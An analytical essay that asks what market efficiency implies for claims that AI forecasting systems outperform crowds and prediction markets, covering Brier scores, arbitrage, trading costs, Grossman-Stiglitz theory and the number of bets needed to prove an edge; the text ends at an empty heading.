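# What market efficiency implies for claims that AI systems outforecast crowds and markets

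## The claims and the hypothesis they challenge

In forecasting research, a forecast is a probability that an event will happen, such as a 30% chance that a central bank cuts interest rates by June. Companies and research groups now build AI systems that produce such forecasts, and some report that their systems outperform people or markets. Economists have a long-standing reason to doubt the claims about markets. Under the efficient market hypothesis, prices reflect the available information, so nobody can use that information to earn abnormal profits reliably. An AI system that reads news sites and public statistics uses information that traders can also read. If the hypothesis holds, such a system should not beat the price for long.

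Discussions of AI forecasting systems often conflate three claims: that an AI matches expert human forecasters, that it beats a crowd forecast (the average or median of many people's probabilities), and that it beats a market price. The Forecasting Research Institute made the first claim in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI systems against people, and superforecasters are people whom the company Good Judgment has certified for their record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute's October 2025 results are consistent with the second claim. According to a reader's comment under *How well can large language models predict the future*, those results showed nearly every leading model from six months earlier beating the public's median forecast when given tools. A 2024 claim of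 superhuman forecasting also compared an AI with a crowd, but it relied on questions that had already been resolved. On market prices, Alexander (2026) relayed a startup founder's account in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of 2 July, of an AI that had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events.

Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others. If superforecasters cannot beat the market price, a system that equals them will not beat it either. Results from ForecastBench hint that they cannot, since some of its questions show forecasters a market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August 2026 and finds none that beat the price after correcting for multiple testing, though the superforecasters' median came close. Conversely, a bot may earn money without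 judging better than a human expert, because it can check hundreds of contracts in the time a person needs for one.

### What an AI forecaster is

Most of the systems behind these claims combine a large language model, usually a commercial one such as Claude or GPT, with a scaffold written by developers. The scaffold is code that takes the model through a research process with prompts and search tools, and sometimes lets it start copies of itself to work on sub-questions. Alexander asked a system from FutureSearch, a company that sells such forecasts, whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three copies and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned a probability of 7%, with 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A system from the rival firm Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The three forecasts are close, but nobody will know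 how accurate they are until 2040.

A language model asked the same question twice will often give two different probabilities, because it chooses its words partly at random. Developers therefore run it several times and take the mean or median, which cancels part of the random variation but not any error that all the runs share. Adding more forecasters does not always help. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared bots with Pro forecasters, whom the forecasting site Metaculus selects for their strong records and pays. A team of the ten best bots trailed the Pros by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

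The last step is calibration, which adjusts a system's probabilities to match how often events happen. If events given a 70% chance have happened 80% of the time, the developer can fit a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and use it to adjust every new forecast. One common curve multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 1.6, a raw 70% becomes about 80%, and a raw 30% becomes about 20%. The adjustment adds no new information about the event.

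It is uncertain how much scaffolding adds to the bare model. Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that it is worth nine months of progress in the underlying models. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after an autumn 2025 tournament and concluded in its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* that scaffolding choices matter much more now that everyone uses frontier models. But in an early 2026 tournament, reported in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, eleven bots ran the same model with different search setups and finished so close together that noise could explain the differences. The choice of search tool, at least, may therefore matter little.

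### Prices and crowds

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Kalshi and Polymarket are the best known. According to an Asterisk article (2026) whose writer runs FutureSearch, the two handle billions of dollars a month, and about 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting.

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if an event happens. If the event has probability *p*, a buyer gains *p* − 0.60 dollars on average. Someone who puts the probability at 70% expects to make 10 cents by buying the contract. Someone who puts it at 50% expects to make 10 cents by buying the "no" contract, which costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen. Buying "yes" pushes the "yes" price up, and buying "no" pushes it down. A probability of 60% is the only one at which neither side expects a gain,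 which is why people read 60 cents as 60%.

A price only approximates a probability, because fees, the wait for the payout and traders' dislike of risk can all move it. The highest price a buyer offers is also usually below the lowest a seller accepts, and analysts take the midpoint, so offers of 58 and 62 cents give 60%. On average the approximation works well. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports on a study of about one million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold (where traders use play money) and Metaculus, in which events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. The study also found systematic over- and underestimation in some important areas. Calibration in this sense is a weak test of forecasting skill. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly share of rainy days as the chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated,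 but someone who also considers that morning's weather can forecast more accurately.

The prices of several contracts together can give a whole probability distribution. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) uses Kalshi's daily temperature contracts. One pays if tomorrow's high is 81°F or lower, another if it is 82–83°F, and so on up to 90°F or higher. Each contract's price gives the probability of its temperature range.

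Crowd forecasts and market prices form differently, though both appear as a single percentage that moves as people change their minds. On Metaculus, members enter probabilities and the site combines them into a Community Prediction. No money changes hands at that number. A member who thinks that 60% should be 80% can enter 80% and collect points if she is right, but hers is one entry among many, so the combined figure barely moves. On Kalshi, she could keep buying until the price reached 80 cents or her money ran out. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that when a signal of high future value is missing from the price, competing traders buy on it and bid the price up until the price reflects it.

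An AI that beats a crowd forecast does not contradict the efficient market hypothesis. A crowd forecast can stay wrong for weeks without anyone missing a chance to profit, because it offers none. Crowds may still be very accurate (Metaculus was among the four platforms in the study that Tabarrok describes), and beating one may be a real achievement.

### The Brier score

Most claims about accuracy are based on the Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

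Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that on the day before the November 2026 Iowa Senate election, the superforecasters' forecast that the Democrat, Josh Turek, would win was 52% and Polymarket's was 43%. Turek won, so the superforecasters' score on that question is (1 − 0.52)², or 0.230, and Polymarket's is (1 − 0.43)², or 0.325, where lower is better. Had Turek lost, the scores would have been 0.270 and 0.185, and Polymarket would have come out ahead by about as much. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in such comparisons, but the larger problem is that one race, with both forecasts near 50%, provides almost no evidence about who forecasts better.

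The score has a property that makes it hard to game. If an event has true probability *p* and the forecaster answers *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when the forecast is *p*. Forecasts that are more or less confident than *p* score worse on average. The other term depends on the question, and skill cannot reduce it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and close to zero for whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

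Because of that second term, Brier scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared. Good Judgment calculated an average Brier score of 0.101 for Polymarket across 16 Senate races, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported the same score for GPT-4.5, the best model in its October 2025 results from ForecastBench. The matching scores do not show that the two are equally accurate, because they answered different questions. Only scores on the same questions, from forecasts made at the same time, can show that one forecaster is more accurate than another.

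### From no-arbitrage to efficiency

No-arbitrage is one of the least demanding conditions that economists place on prices. It requires that no set of trades yield a riskless profit. Suppose a "yes" contract costs 57 cents and the "no" contract on the same event costs 40. Someone who buys both spends 97 cents and earns 3 cents whatever happens, because one of the two must pay a dollar. Traders who notice will buy both until the sum is back near a dollar. It may stay a little below, because a 3-cent gap isn't profitable for anyone who pays 4 cents in fees. If the two contracts trade on different exchanges, their settlement rules must also match, or the buyer could find that neither pays. The same condition applies to the rungs of a temperature ladder, since exactly one of them will pay.

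A "yes" at 20 cents and a "no" at 80 cents satisfy no-arbitrage even when every newspaper reports that the event is all but certain. Market efficiency rules out such prices. *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), the survey by the economist Eugene Fama that gave the hypothesis its usual form, defined an efficient market as one in which prices always "fully reflect" available information, and sorted tests of efficiency by the information they concern. Weak-form tests concern past prices, so people who study charts can't profit from them in a weak-form efficient market. Semi-strong tests concern obviously public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits. Strong-form tests concern whether some investors, such as company insiders, profit from information that others lack. A claim that an AI forecaster beats the market using web searches challenges the semi-strong form.

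"Fully reflect" is too vague to test, as Fama himself pointed out, and he replaced it with a statement about expected values. Write Φ for the information available today, and *x* for the difference between tomorrow's price and the price that Φ led investors to expect. Then in an efficient market

E(*x* | Φ) = 0,

which Fama called a "fair game". A trading system that uses nothing beyond Φ cannot expect more than the normal return. For an event contract the condition becomes very simple. The contract ends at one dollar or at zero, so its expected value given Φ is just the probability of the event given Φ. Leaving aside interest and any reward for bearing risk, the price should equal that probability, and no cleverer reading of Φ should yield a better one.

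Fama called this an "extreme null hypothesis" and did not expect it to be literally true. He wrote that disagreement among investors about what the news implies does not make the market inefficient unless some of them can "consistently make better evaluations of available information" than the price reflects. People who say their AI beats the market using public sources are claiming that it can do this.

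In the sequel, also titled *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) granted that the extreme version is surely false because it requires information and trading to cost nothing. He considered the joint hypothesis problem a more serious obstacle. Any test of efficiency also tests some model of normal returns, so when a strategy earns more than the model predicts, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong. The problem is severe for stocks, where a fund that beats the index may only have taken on more risk. It should be much milder for a contract on tomorrow's temperature in one city, because the outcome has little to do with the rest of anyone's wealth. That makes event contracts a cleaner place to test a forecaster.

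Michael Jensen had already offered a more practical definition in 1978, which *Pricing and Valuation under the Real-World Measure* (2013) reproduces. A market is efficient with respect to some body of information if nobody can make economic profits by trading on it, where economic profits are "risk adjusted returns net of all costs". Suppose that public information, read as well as possible, puts an event at 62% while the contract costs 60 cents and a trade costs 3 cents. The market is then inefficient by the strict definition but efficient by Jensen's, because the 2-cent error is smaller than the cost of trading on it. An AI system's lower Brier score than the market price is therefore evidence against the strict version only. Evidence against Jensen's version would have to be profits that remain after fees and the cost of running the system.

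*Pricing and Valuation under the Real-World Measure* also quotes an extended definition of efficiency, which makes it relative to the information, the forecasting models that turn information into predictions, and the search technologies that select among those models. A market can then be efficient for everyone who uses the models of 2020 and inefficient for the first person to have a better one, even if they all have the same information. Profits from a new AI forecaster would not prove that traders had been careless with the information and models they already had. Those profits would also tend to shrink as other traders acquired similar tools, which the founder in Alexander's post said was already starting to happen to him on Kalshi.

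## What market efficiency implies for a forecaster better than the price

Market efficiency supplies a short argument against any system that claims to beat a price by reading the web.

1. The price of a contract already reflects all public information about the event.
2. The system uses only public information.
3. So the system's forecasts contain nothing that the price lacks, and trading on them cannot earn a reliable profit after costs.

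The conclusion follows by simple algebra. Let *q* be the price, *f* the system's forecast and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. If the price equals the event's probability given public information, then *y* − *q* averages zero over any group of contracts that a trader picks out using public information alone. "All contracts where *f* is at least ten points above *q*" is such a group, so buying them gains nothing before fees and loses money after them. The same fact fixes the expected Brier scores:

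E((*y* − *f*)²) = E((*y* − *q*)²) + E((*f* − *q*)²).

If the market is efficient, the system must score worse than the price by exactly the mean squared distance between the two. A system that typically sits ten points from the price would score 0.01 worse, and it could match the price's score only by copying the price. Results on ForecastBench look much like this. According to Dominus, 442 of the 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they could see.

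### Which premise a claim denies

Market efficiency does not require every trader to be well informed. Fama listed conditions that would guarantee it: trading costs nothing, information is free, and everyone agrees on what the information implies. No real market meets them, but he noted that a market may be efficient as long as "sufficient numbers" of investors have ready access to the information. Research on the Iowa Electronic Markets, small election markets that academics run, found that accurate prices often depended on a small group of traders who corrected the biases of the less active ones (summarised in Maresca, 2026, *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*).

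A firm that says its language model interprets the news better than traders do denies this premise in its semi-strong form. Claiming to beat the market with a model that uses only past prices means denying the weak form too, even though past prices are the easiest information for rivals to get. Small departures from the weak form exist. In his 1991 survey, Fama reported that one week's return on a portfolio of the largest New York stocks had a correlation of 0.09 with the next week's, which explains less than 1% of the variation. For small stocks the correlation was around 0.3, though part of that is an artefact of small stocks trading less often. The large-stock correlation is so weak that profits from trading on it may not cover the trading costs.

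The premise about inputs does not hold for a system with private data, such as a retailer's unpublished sales records, so only strong-form efficiency would rule out its beating the price. Few people defend the strong form. Fama's survey cites evidence that company insiders know things that prices do not fully reflect. *ForesightFlow* (2026), which proposes a score for information leaks in prediction markets, concludes from case studies that those markets are not strong-form efficient either. Profits from private data are therefore unsurprising and are poor evidence of forecasting skill.

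A firm might also claim only that its system does the same research as everyone else at a lower cost. That claim barely conflicts with either premise. Whether the firm can profit from the system depends on how accurate prices can be when research costs money.

### Why prices must leave something for research

If a price reflected everything that research could uncover, nobody who paid for research would earn anything back, because everyone could get the same knowledge free from the price. People would stop paying for research, the price would no longer reflect any, and the first person to do some would profit. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), concluded that such a market has no equilibrium. Prices have to be wrong often enough for the people who correct them to earn back what they spend on research.

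In their model, a trader can pay a cost *c* to learn something about an asset's final value, or pay nothing and infer what she can from the price. The price gives a blurred view of what the researchers know, because the supply of the asset also varies at random. When few traders do research it pays well, so more of them take it up. The price then reveals more of what they know, and their advantage shrinks until researchers and free riders do equally well. At that point

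variance left after seeing only the price ÷ variance left after research = *e*^(2*ac*),

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. If *ac* is 0.05, someone who relies on the price faces about 11% more variance than someone who paid for research. If the cost of research falls by nine tenths, the figure is 1%.

The formula does not include the amount of random trading. More random trading makes the price less informative, but it also raises the reward for research, which attracts enough new researchers to offset the loss. The two effects cancel exactly only under the model's assumptions about risk and probability distributions, but the result suggests that the sports fans who dominate Kalshi need not make its prices less accurate, while their money supports more researchers.

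Recent theory gives other reasons for prices to stay imperfect. *On the Possibility of Informationally Inefficient Markets Without Noise* (2026) derives a positive return to research without random trading, because the price combines researchers' knowledge imperfectly. In *Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (2026), when traders use machine learning, the price never fully reveals their information. Adding more of these traders can reduce welfare, because they come to rely on the price instead of varied information of their own.

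### When research becomes cheap

If a trader can buy 2,000 contracts before the price moves against her, and her research costs $400, the price must be wrong by at least 20 cents for her to break even, before fees. The FutureSearch forecast in Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cost $8, and at that cost an error of 0.4 cents is enough. An AI system can therefore profit from 5-cent errors that would not cover the trader's research costs, even if it reads the evidence no better than she does.

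Those errors last only while few traders have such a system. Timmermann and Granger (2002) argued in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting* that stable forecasting patterns "will self-destruct" once many investors discover them, because the investors' trades move the price.

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and the best system in the world gives the event a 70% chance. The system's owner buys until the price is close to 70 cents. Anyone who then compares the forecast with the price will record a tie, although the price is accurate only because the system traded. If ten firms run equally good systems whose errors are partly independent, the price will settle somewhere near the average of their forecasts. Each firm will then score slightly worse than the price, for the same reason that the median of several runs of a model usually beats a single run. A system can therefore forecast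 better than any human and still fail to beat a market in which equally good systems trade, so beating market prices in 2024 is weak evidence that a system will beat them in 2026.

Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, simulated this process. All investors in his model see the same public records and each also has a private clue, but some have an AI that extracts more from the records. With correctly fitted forecasts, the value of the extra computation is

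I(payoff; *M* | *p*, *s*, *F*) ÷ *γ*,

where *I* measures the reduction in uncertainty about the payoff, *M* is the additional public history that the better AI can process, *p* is the price, *s* the investor's clue, *F* the simpler analysis available to everyone, and *γ* the investor's caution about risk. Extra computation is worth only what it adds to the price and the clue. As the advanced AI spreads, the gain from upgrading to it falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102 in the model's units of money. In separate simulated markets, where neural networks learned from data and then traded, the gain fell by 44%. It stayed above zero in both.

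When investors can make better forecasts from public data, they give less weight to their private information, so less of it reaches the price. In one of Shimao's examples, the precision with which the price reveals new private information drops by about 16%. He also tested this effect on language models by giving them a hypothetical private estimate of a company's earnings. GPT-6.1 Sol moved its forecast about 6% less in response than the older GPT-5.2 did. The difference is small and comes from 50 cases, but it is in the expected direction. As more investors use AI to analyze public data, prices could become harder to beat with published information while reflecting less unpublished information.

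Trading may also decline. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, once research is so cheap that everybody does it, traders hold nearly the same beliefs and have little reason to trade. A slightly better forecaster would then find few people to bet against.

### What counts as a normal return

Because of the joint hypothesis problem, whether a stock fund appears to have skill can depend on the model used to calculate its normal return. Suppose an AI-run fund earns 15% in a year when the stock index earns 10% and government bills earn 3%. If the fund's holdings swing 1.5 times as much as the index, the usual model puts its normal return at 3 + 1.5 × 7 = 13.5%, which leaves 1.5 points of apparent skill. If the model also adds 2 points as the usual reward for holding small companies, the normal return rises to 15.5%, half a point more than the fund earned.

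The same ambiguity affects research on long-run returns. Fama cited estimates that as much as 40% of the variation in stock returns over two to ten years is predictable, and explained that irrational bubbles would look just like rational changes in the return investors demand. One AI company told Alexander that it was beating the stock market by 25% with a "market-neutral" portfolio, meaning one built so that rises and falls in the whole market roughly cancel out. That addresses market risk but leaves other risks in place.

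Fama thought that event studies, which track a stock around an announcement, came closest to separating efficiency from the model of normal returns. Over a day or two, the normal return is tiny compared with the jump that the news causes. Betting contracts separate the two even more cleanly. Moskowitz (2021), in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, pointed out that bets are unrelated to the wider economy and have a final value that does not depend on what bettors do. A bet on Saturday's match has a known value by Saturday night, whereas a stock can stay overpriced for years without anyone being able to prove it. Moskowitz used this to show that betting prices contain real errors in the form of momentum, a tendency for recent price moves to continue for a while. The errors survived because the profits from trading on them did not cover transaction costs.

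The joint hypothesis problem arises again for contracts that run for a long time or depend on the economy. At 4% interest, a 60% chance of a dollar in a year is worth 57.7 cents today, so a price of 58 cents doesn't mean the market has underestimated the probability. A recession contract pays when most people are poorer, so some buyers may pay more than the true probability to get the insurance. A system that sold such contracts at a profit year after year might only be earning insurance premiums, not forecasting better than the market.

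### Profits without foresight

Some profits require no forecast. A trader who buys both "yes" and "no" on the same event for a combined 97 cents needn't know anything about the event. She only has to notice the gap before other traders do, which is easier for software that watches thousands of prices at once. A bot can also profit by buying in the seconds after an official announcement, before the price reflects the outcome. These trades demonstrate speed rather than forecasting skill. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) show in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* that even a forecaster less accurate than the price can make money, so a bot's total earnings do not show whether it predicts better than the market.

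Arbitrage is rarely as safe in practice as the arithmetic suggests. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives the example of two identical bond futures, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur who buys the first and sells the second has to deposit 6,500 marks with the exchanges. If the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 before the gap closes, she immediately owes another 5,000. If she can't find the money, she must close the trade at a loss, even though she was right about where prices would end up. Most arbitrageurs also invest other people's money, and backers who see a loss may withdraw their funds, often when the gap is widest and the trade most attractive. Buyers of event contracts pay the full price at the start, so they face no demands for further deposits, but those who invest other people's money can still have it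 withdrawn.

### "If it is so good, why isn't it rich?"

The natural objection to any claim of superior forecasting is that the forecaster should be able to profit by trading. The objection has some force, because a trading profit is harder to fake than a benchmark score, but it assumes that anyone who knows a price is wrong can make money from it.

A distinction from outside the economics literature separates efficient prices from inexploitable ones. A price is efficient, relative to a group of people, if none of them can tell whether it is too high or too low. It is inexploitable if some of them can tell but have no way to profit. House prices in a boom town may be inexploitable without being efficient. A sceptic can be confident that they are too high, but she cannot sell houses she does not own, so her opinion has little effect on prices. On an event exchange she could buy "no", although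 other obstacles would remain.

The size of a market limits how much a better forecaster can earn. Asterisk counted 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket about risks such as wars and bank failures, and the median one had attracted $82,000 of trading. A system that accounted for a tenth of that, buying at 50 cents a contract and earning 3 cents on each after fees, would make about $490. Exchanges may also cap each trader's position. The founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million told Alexander that he could not do the same starting from $2 million, because Kalshi has only so much easy money.

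Fees and spreads can eliminate any remaining profit. Gu and colleagues cite a leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into prediction-market trades. Every agent on it lost money, although several were more accurate than the market.

A long wait for settlement can also keep traders from correcting a price. Maresca gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents when the true probability is 60%. If it settles tomorrow, the buyer expects a 20% return overnight. If it settles in five years, she still expects 20%, but a bond that pays 4% a year would earn her more with far less risk, so she doesn't buy and the price stays wrong. Prices of distant, unlikely events tend to stay too high because correcting an overpriced contract ties up more money. If a contract costs 20 cents and should cost 18, a trader has to buy "no" for 80 cents to make an expected gain of 2 cents. If it should cost 22, she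 can get the same expected gain by buying "yes" for 20 cents, so traders correct underpricing more readily.

The size of this bias is unclear. Maresca cites a study of 1,787 markets on Intrade, an earlier exchange, that found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points. In his own simulations, which used language models as traders, moving settlement from four days away to two years away added only 0.72 points of bias, and paying interest on positions removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy. Kalshi has paid interest since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. Simulated traders may be more patient than people, so his estimate of the bias may be too low. A system that outscores prices on events years away may still have found errors that other traders knew about and ignored.

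Some owners of a forecaster better than the price cannot legally trade on its forecasts, because many jurisdictions restrict who may use prediction markets. Others would rather sell the forecasts. FutureSearch sells them on questions such as the rate of colds in 2040, where a bet would tie up money for more than a decade. A company that can earn a few hundred dollars by trading in a typical market may well earn more by selling forecasts to customers.

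These replies work best for markets that are small or take a long time to settle. They are much less convincing for large stocks or contracts on US interest rates. Asterisk reports that the interest-rate contracts account for 85% of the $1.25 billion traded on Kalshi and Polymarket in markets that help people interpret economic news. A forecaster with a reliable edge in these larger markets could bet a lot of money, see results within weeks and raise money from investors if they had none. A company that sells forecasts can also trade on them, and a good trading record would be excellent advertising. The lack of a fortune is therefore much stronger evidence against a claim to beat deep markets than against a claim about obscure contracts, where it counts for little.

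### Crowd forecasts

Since nobody can profit by correcting a crowd forecast, market efficiency gives little reason to doubt a claim to beat one. The accuracy of a Metaculus Community Prediction depends on how many members enter a forecast, how good they are and how often they update. An inexpensive system that reads the news every hour could beat it without any unusual insight.

The exception is a crowd that can see a market price for the same question. If its members copy the price, a system that beats them is beating something close to the price.

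### Signs of a real edge

If a system does have an edge over the price, five signs should show up in its record.

**A system can be less accurate than the price and still improve it when the two are combined.** Suppose the price typically misses the true probability by 4 percentage points and the system by 8, and their errors are independent. The best combination gives the system a weight of 4² ÷ (4² + 8²), or 20%, and misses by about 3.6 points. Under semi-strong efficiency, the right weight for a system that reads public sources is zero. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.075 for a system that is given the market price, against 0.096 for the price alone on the same questions. An earlier system that was also given the price scored 0.109, so it would have done better by repeating the price.

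**Later prices move towards its forecasts.** In an efficient market, nobody can predict from public information which way a price will move. If the price is 60 and the forecast is 70, the price a week later should still average about 60. An average of 64 across many such cases would mean that prices were gradually incorporating information the forecasts already reflected. This test gives results before the events resolve, and one surprising outcome distorts it less than it would a score based on outcomes. Researchers should run it on forecasts that nobody traded on, because a bot's own purchases also push the price towards its forecast.

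The profit has to survive trading costs, so the calculation has to use prices at which the system could have bought. If the best offer to buy a contract is 58 cents and the best offer to sell is 62, a buyer pays 62. A forecast of 63% is 3 points above the midpoint but is worth only 1 cent before fees. Moskowitz found real momentum in sports betting, but betting on it was not profitable after costs.

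**The edge is largest in thinly traded markets.** Research costs are spread over fewer contracts there, so errors have to be larger before they are worth correcting. If a system reports the same edge in the busiest markets as in the quietest, readers should suspect a problem with its data, such as leaked information from after the forecast date. However, the evidence that thin markets are less accurate is mixed. Asterisk found that heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more.

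**An edge shrinks as more money is traded on it.** Each trade on a good forecast removes some of the error that made it profitable, and competitors with similar systems remove more. An edge that stays the same size for years, while its owner bets more and others copy the method, is more likely to be payment for bearing a risk the test left out.

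## From accuracy to profit, and how many forecasts a proof needs

All five signs of a real edge are averages, and an average over a few dozen bets mostly reflects luck. The smaller the edge, the more bets it takes to distinguish it from luck.

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents, an AI system forecasts 70%, and the event's true probability is also 70%. A buyer gains 40 cents with probability 0.7 and loses 60 cents with probability 0.3, for an average profit of 10 cents. But the standard deviation of the profit, which measures how far a typical result lies from the average, is √(0.7 × 0.3) dollars, or about 46 cents.

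Over *n* independent bets like this one, the average profit has a standard error of 46 ÷ √*n* cents. Researchers usually want a result at least two standard errors from zero before they rule out luck, and the expected result reaches that mark when

*n* = 4*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* − *c*)²,

where *p* is the true probability and *c* is the cost of the contract. Here *n* is 84. Because the edge enters as a square, small edges are very hard to detect. If the true probability is 62% and the system forecasts 62%, the edge is 2 cents and *n* is about 2,350. A bot that finds ten independent bets a day would need almost eight months.

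Even these numbers are low. With 84 bets, a system that really has the 10-cent edge will miss the two-standard-error mark about half the time, because its luck is as likely to be bad as good. It needs about 170 bets to have an 80% chance of reaching it.

### After fees and the spread

Buyers pay more than the midpoint price. Kalshi and Polymarket both charge a fee per contract of *r* × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the price and *r* is a rate that the exchange sets. The fee is highest at 50 cents and shrinks towards zero at either extreme. Kalshi gave its rate as 0.07 in a filing with its American regulator, and InGame (2026), a betting-news site, listed the same rate on 1 September. According to Kalshi's *Fees*, some markets have different fees, often because of a special event such as an election. Polymarket's rate is 0.05 on elections, sports and finance, 0.01 on economics and weather,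 and zero on geopolitics. Until 20 November 2026, its rate on economics and weather was also 0.05.

Another cost is the spread, which InGame puts at 1–2 cents in busy markets and 5–10 cents or more in thin ones. With a 2-cent spread around a 60-cent midpoint, a buyer who wants the contract now pays 61 cents plus the fee. The table shows the effect on the two bets, assuming the buyer holds until settlement.

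| Purchase | Total cost | Profit if truth is 70% | Bets needed | Profit if truth is 62% | Bets needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the midpoint, no fee | 60.0¢ | 10.0¢ | 84 | 2.0¢ | 2,350 |
| Kalshi | 62.7¢ | 7.3¢ | 156 | −0.7¢ | – |
| Polymarket, election | 62.2¢ | 7.8¢ | 138 | −0.2¢ | – |
| Polymarket, weather | 61.2¢ | 8.8¢ | 110 | 0.8¢ | 16,200 |

The 10-cent edge is still profitable after the spread and fees, though proving it on Kalshi takes nearly twice as many bets as it would without them. The 2-cent edge becomes a loss on Kalshi and on Polymarket's election contracts. On Polymarket's weather contracts it shrinks to 0.8 cents, and someone who made one such bet a day would need 44 years to prove it. A simulation that trades at the midpoint without fees would show a profit in all of these cases.

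Edges tend to be larger in thin markets, but so are spreads. If the spread is 10 cents, the buyer pays 65 cents plus a 1.6-cent fee on Kalshi. She keeps 3.4 cents of her 10-cent edge and needs about 720 bets to show that profit.

A patient trader can avoid part of this cost by offering 59 cents and waiting for a seller. Kalshi charges her a quarter of the usual fee, and if the order fills, she has an expected profit of 2.6 cents even with the 62% forecast. But her order is most likely to fill when a seller has just learned something that makes the contract worth less than 59 cents, so the contracts she buys are worse than average.

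### Being on the right side and being closer

A trader who buys one contract at 60 cents earns *p* − 0.60 dollars on average, where *p* is the true probability. Forecasts of 61%, 70% and 99% would all lead her to make the same purchase, which makes money on average if *p* is above 60%. To earn a profit before costs, a system only has to be right about whether the true probability is above or below the price.

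A better Brier score takes more. With outcome *y*, equal to 1 or 0, a forecast of 70% improves on a price of 60% by

(0.60 − *y*)² − (0.70 − *y*)² = 0.2 × (*y* − 0.65).

If a contract trades at 60 cents and a system forecasts 70%, the system's Brier score is better than the price's on average only if the true probability is above 65%, halfway between the two. If the true probability is 64%, the system has a worse Brier score than the price but still earns an average of 4 cents on each contract it buys. So a profitable trading record does not prove that a system's probabilities are more accurate than the market's, because a system can profit from forecasts that are badly overconfident but on the correct side of the price.

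The formula also shows how many more questions it takes to prove greater accuracy than to prove profit. Its right-hand side is the profit on a fifth of a contract bought at 65 cents, so the earlier sample-size formula applies with *c* = 0.65. If the true probability is 70%, its distance from *c* falls from 10 points to 5, and the number of questions rises from 84 to 336. For the 62% forecast, the number rises from about 2,350 to about 9,400. The factor of four holds whenever the forecast equals the true probability, because *c* is then halfway between the market price and the true probability, which halves the distance.

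Live tournaments often have a few hundred questions. That is enough to detect a system that is typically 10 points better than the market price, if such a system exists, but far too few to detect one that is 2 points better. A system that ties with the market over 300 questions could still have a real edge that is too small to detect.

### Markets that pay for accuracy

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) proposed market scoring rules, which make profit and accuracy the same thing by paying each forecaster only for her improvement on the forecast before hers. If a company instead paid each expert according to her own Brier score, it would have to pay fifty times to consult fifty experts. Under a market scoring rule, if one expert moves the forecast from 60% to 65% and another moves it to 70%, the two payments add up to what one expert would have received for moving it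 straight from 60% to 70%, so a group costs no more than an individual.

The scheme can run as an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and changes it by a fixed rule as people trade. In a version based on the Brier score, the program might raise its price by half a cent for every contract it sells. A forecaster who thinks the price should be 70 cents instead of 60 buys 20 contracts. She pays 60 cents for the first and almost 70 for the last, 65 on average. If the event happens, she gains 20 × $0.35 = $7, and if it doesn't, she loses 20 × $0.65 = $13. Compared with the original price, her forecast's Brier score is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't, a hundredth of her gain or loss in dollars.

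With this market maker, a forecaster who moves the price to her own forecast makes money on average only if her forecast is closer to the true probability than the old price was. If the true probability is 64%, the purchase loses 20 cents on average. The company that sponsors the market covers the payments, and at this scale it can lose no more than $25 on a market that opens at 50%.

In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) argued for a market scoring rule based on the logarithm of the probability instead of the Brier score. One advantage is that when people bet on one event on the condition that another happens, only the logarithmic rule leaves the probability of the condition unchanged.

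Kalshi and Polymarket instead run order books, in which traders post offers and the exchange matches them. An automated market maker needs a subsidy for every market, which is impractical for an exchange with thousands of them, and Polymarket replaced its own with an order book. On an order book, the price a buyer pays depends on what sellers are offering. If someone offers 20 contracts at 60 cents, she can buy them all at 60, so Hanson's link between profit and accuracy no longer holds.

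### Proper betting

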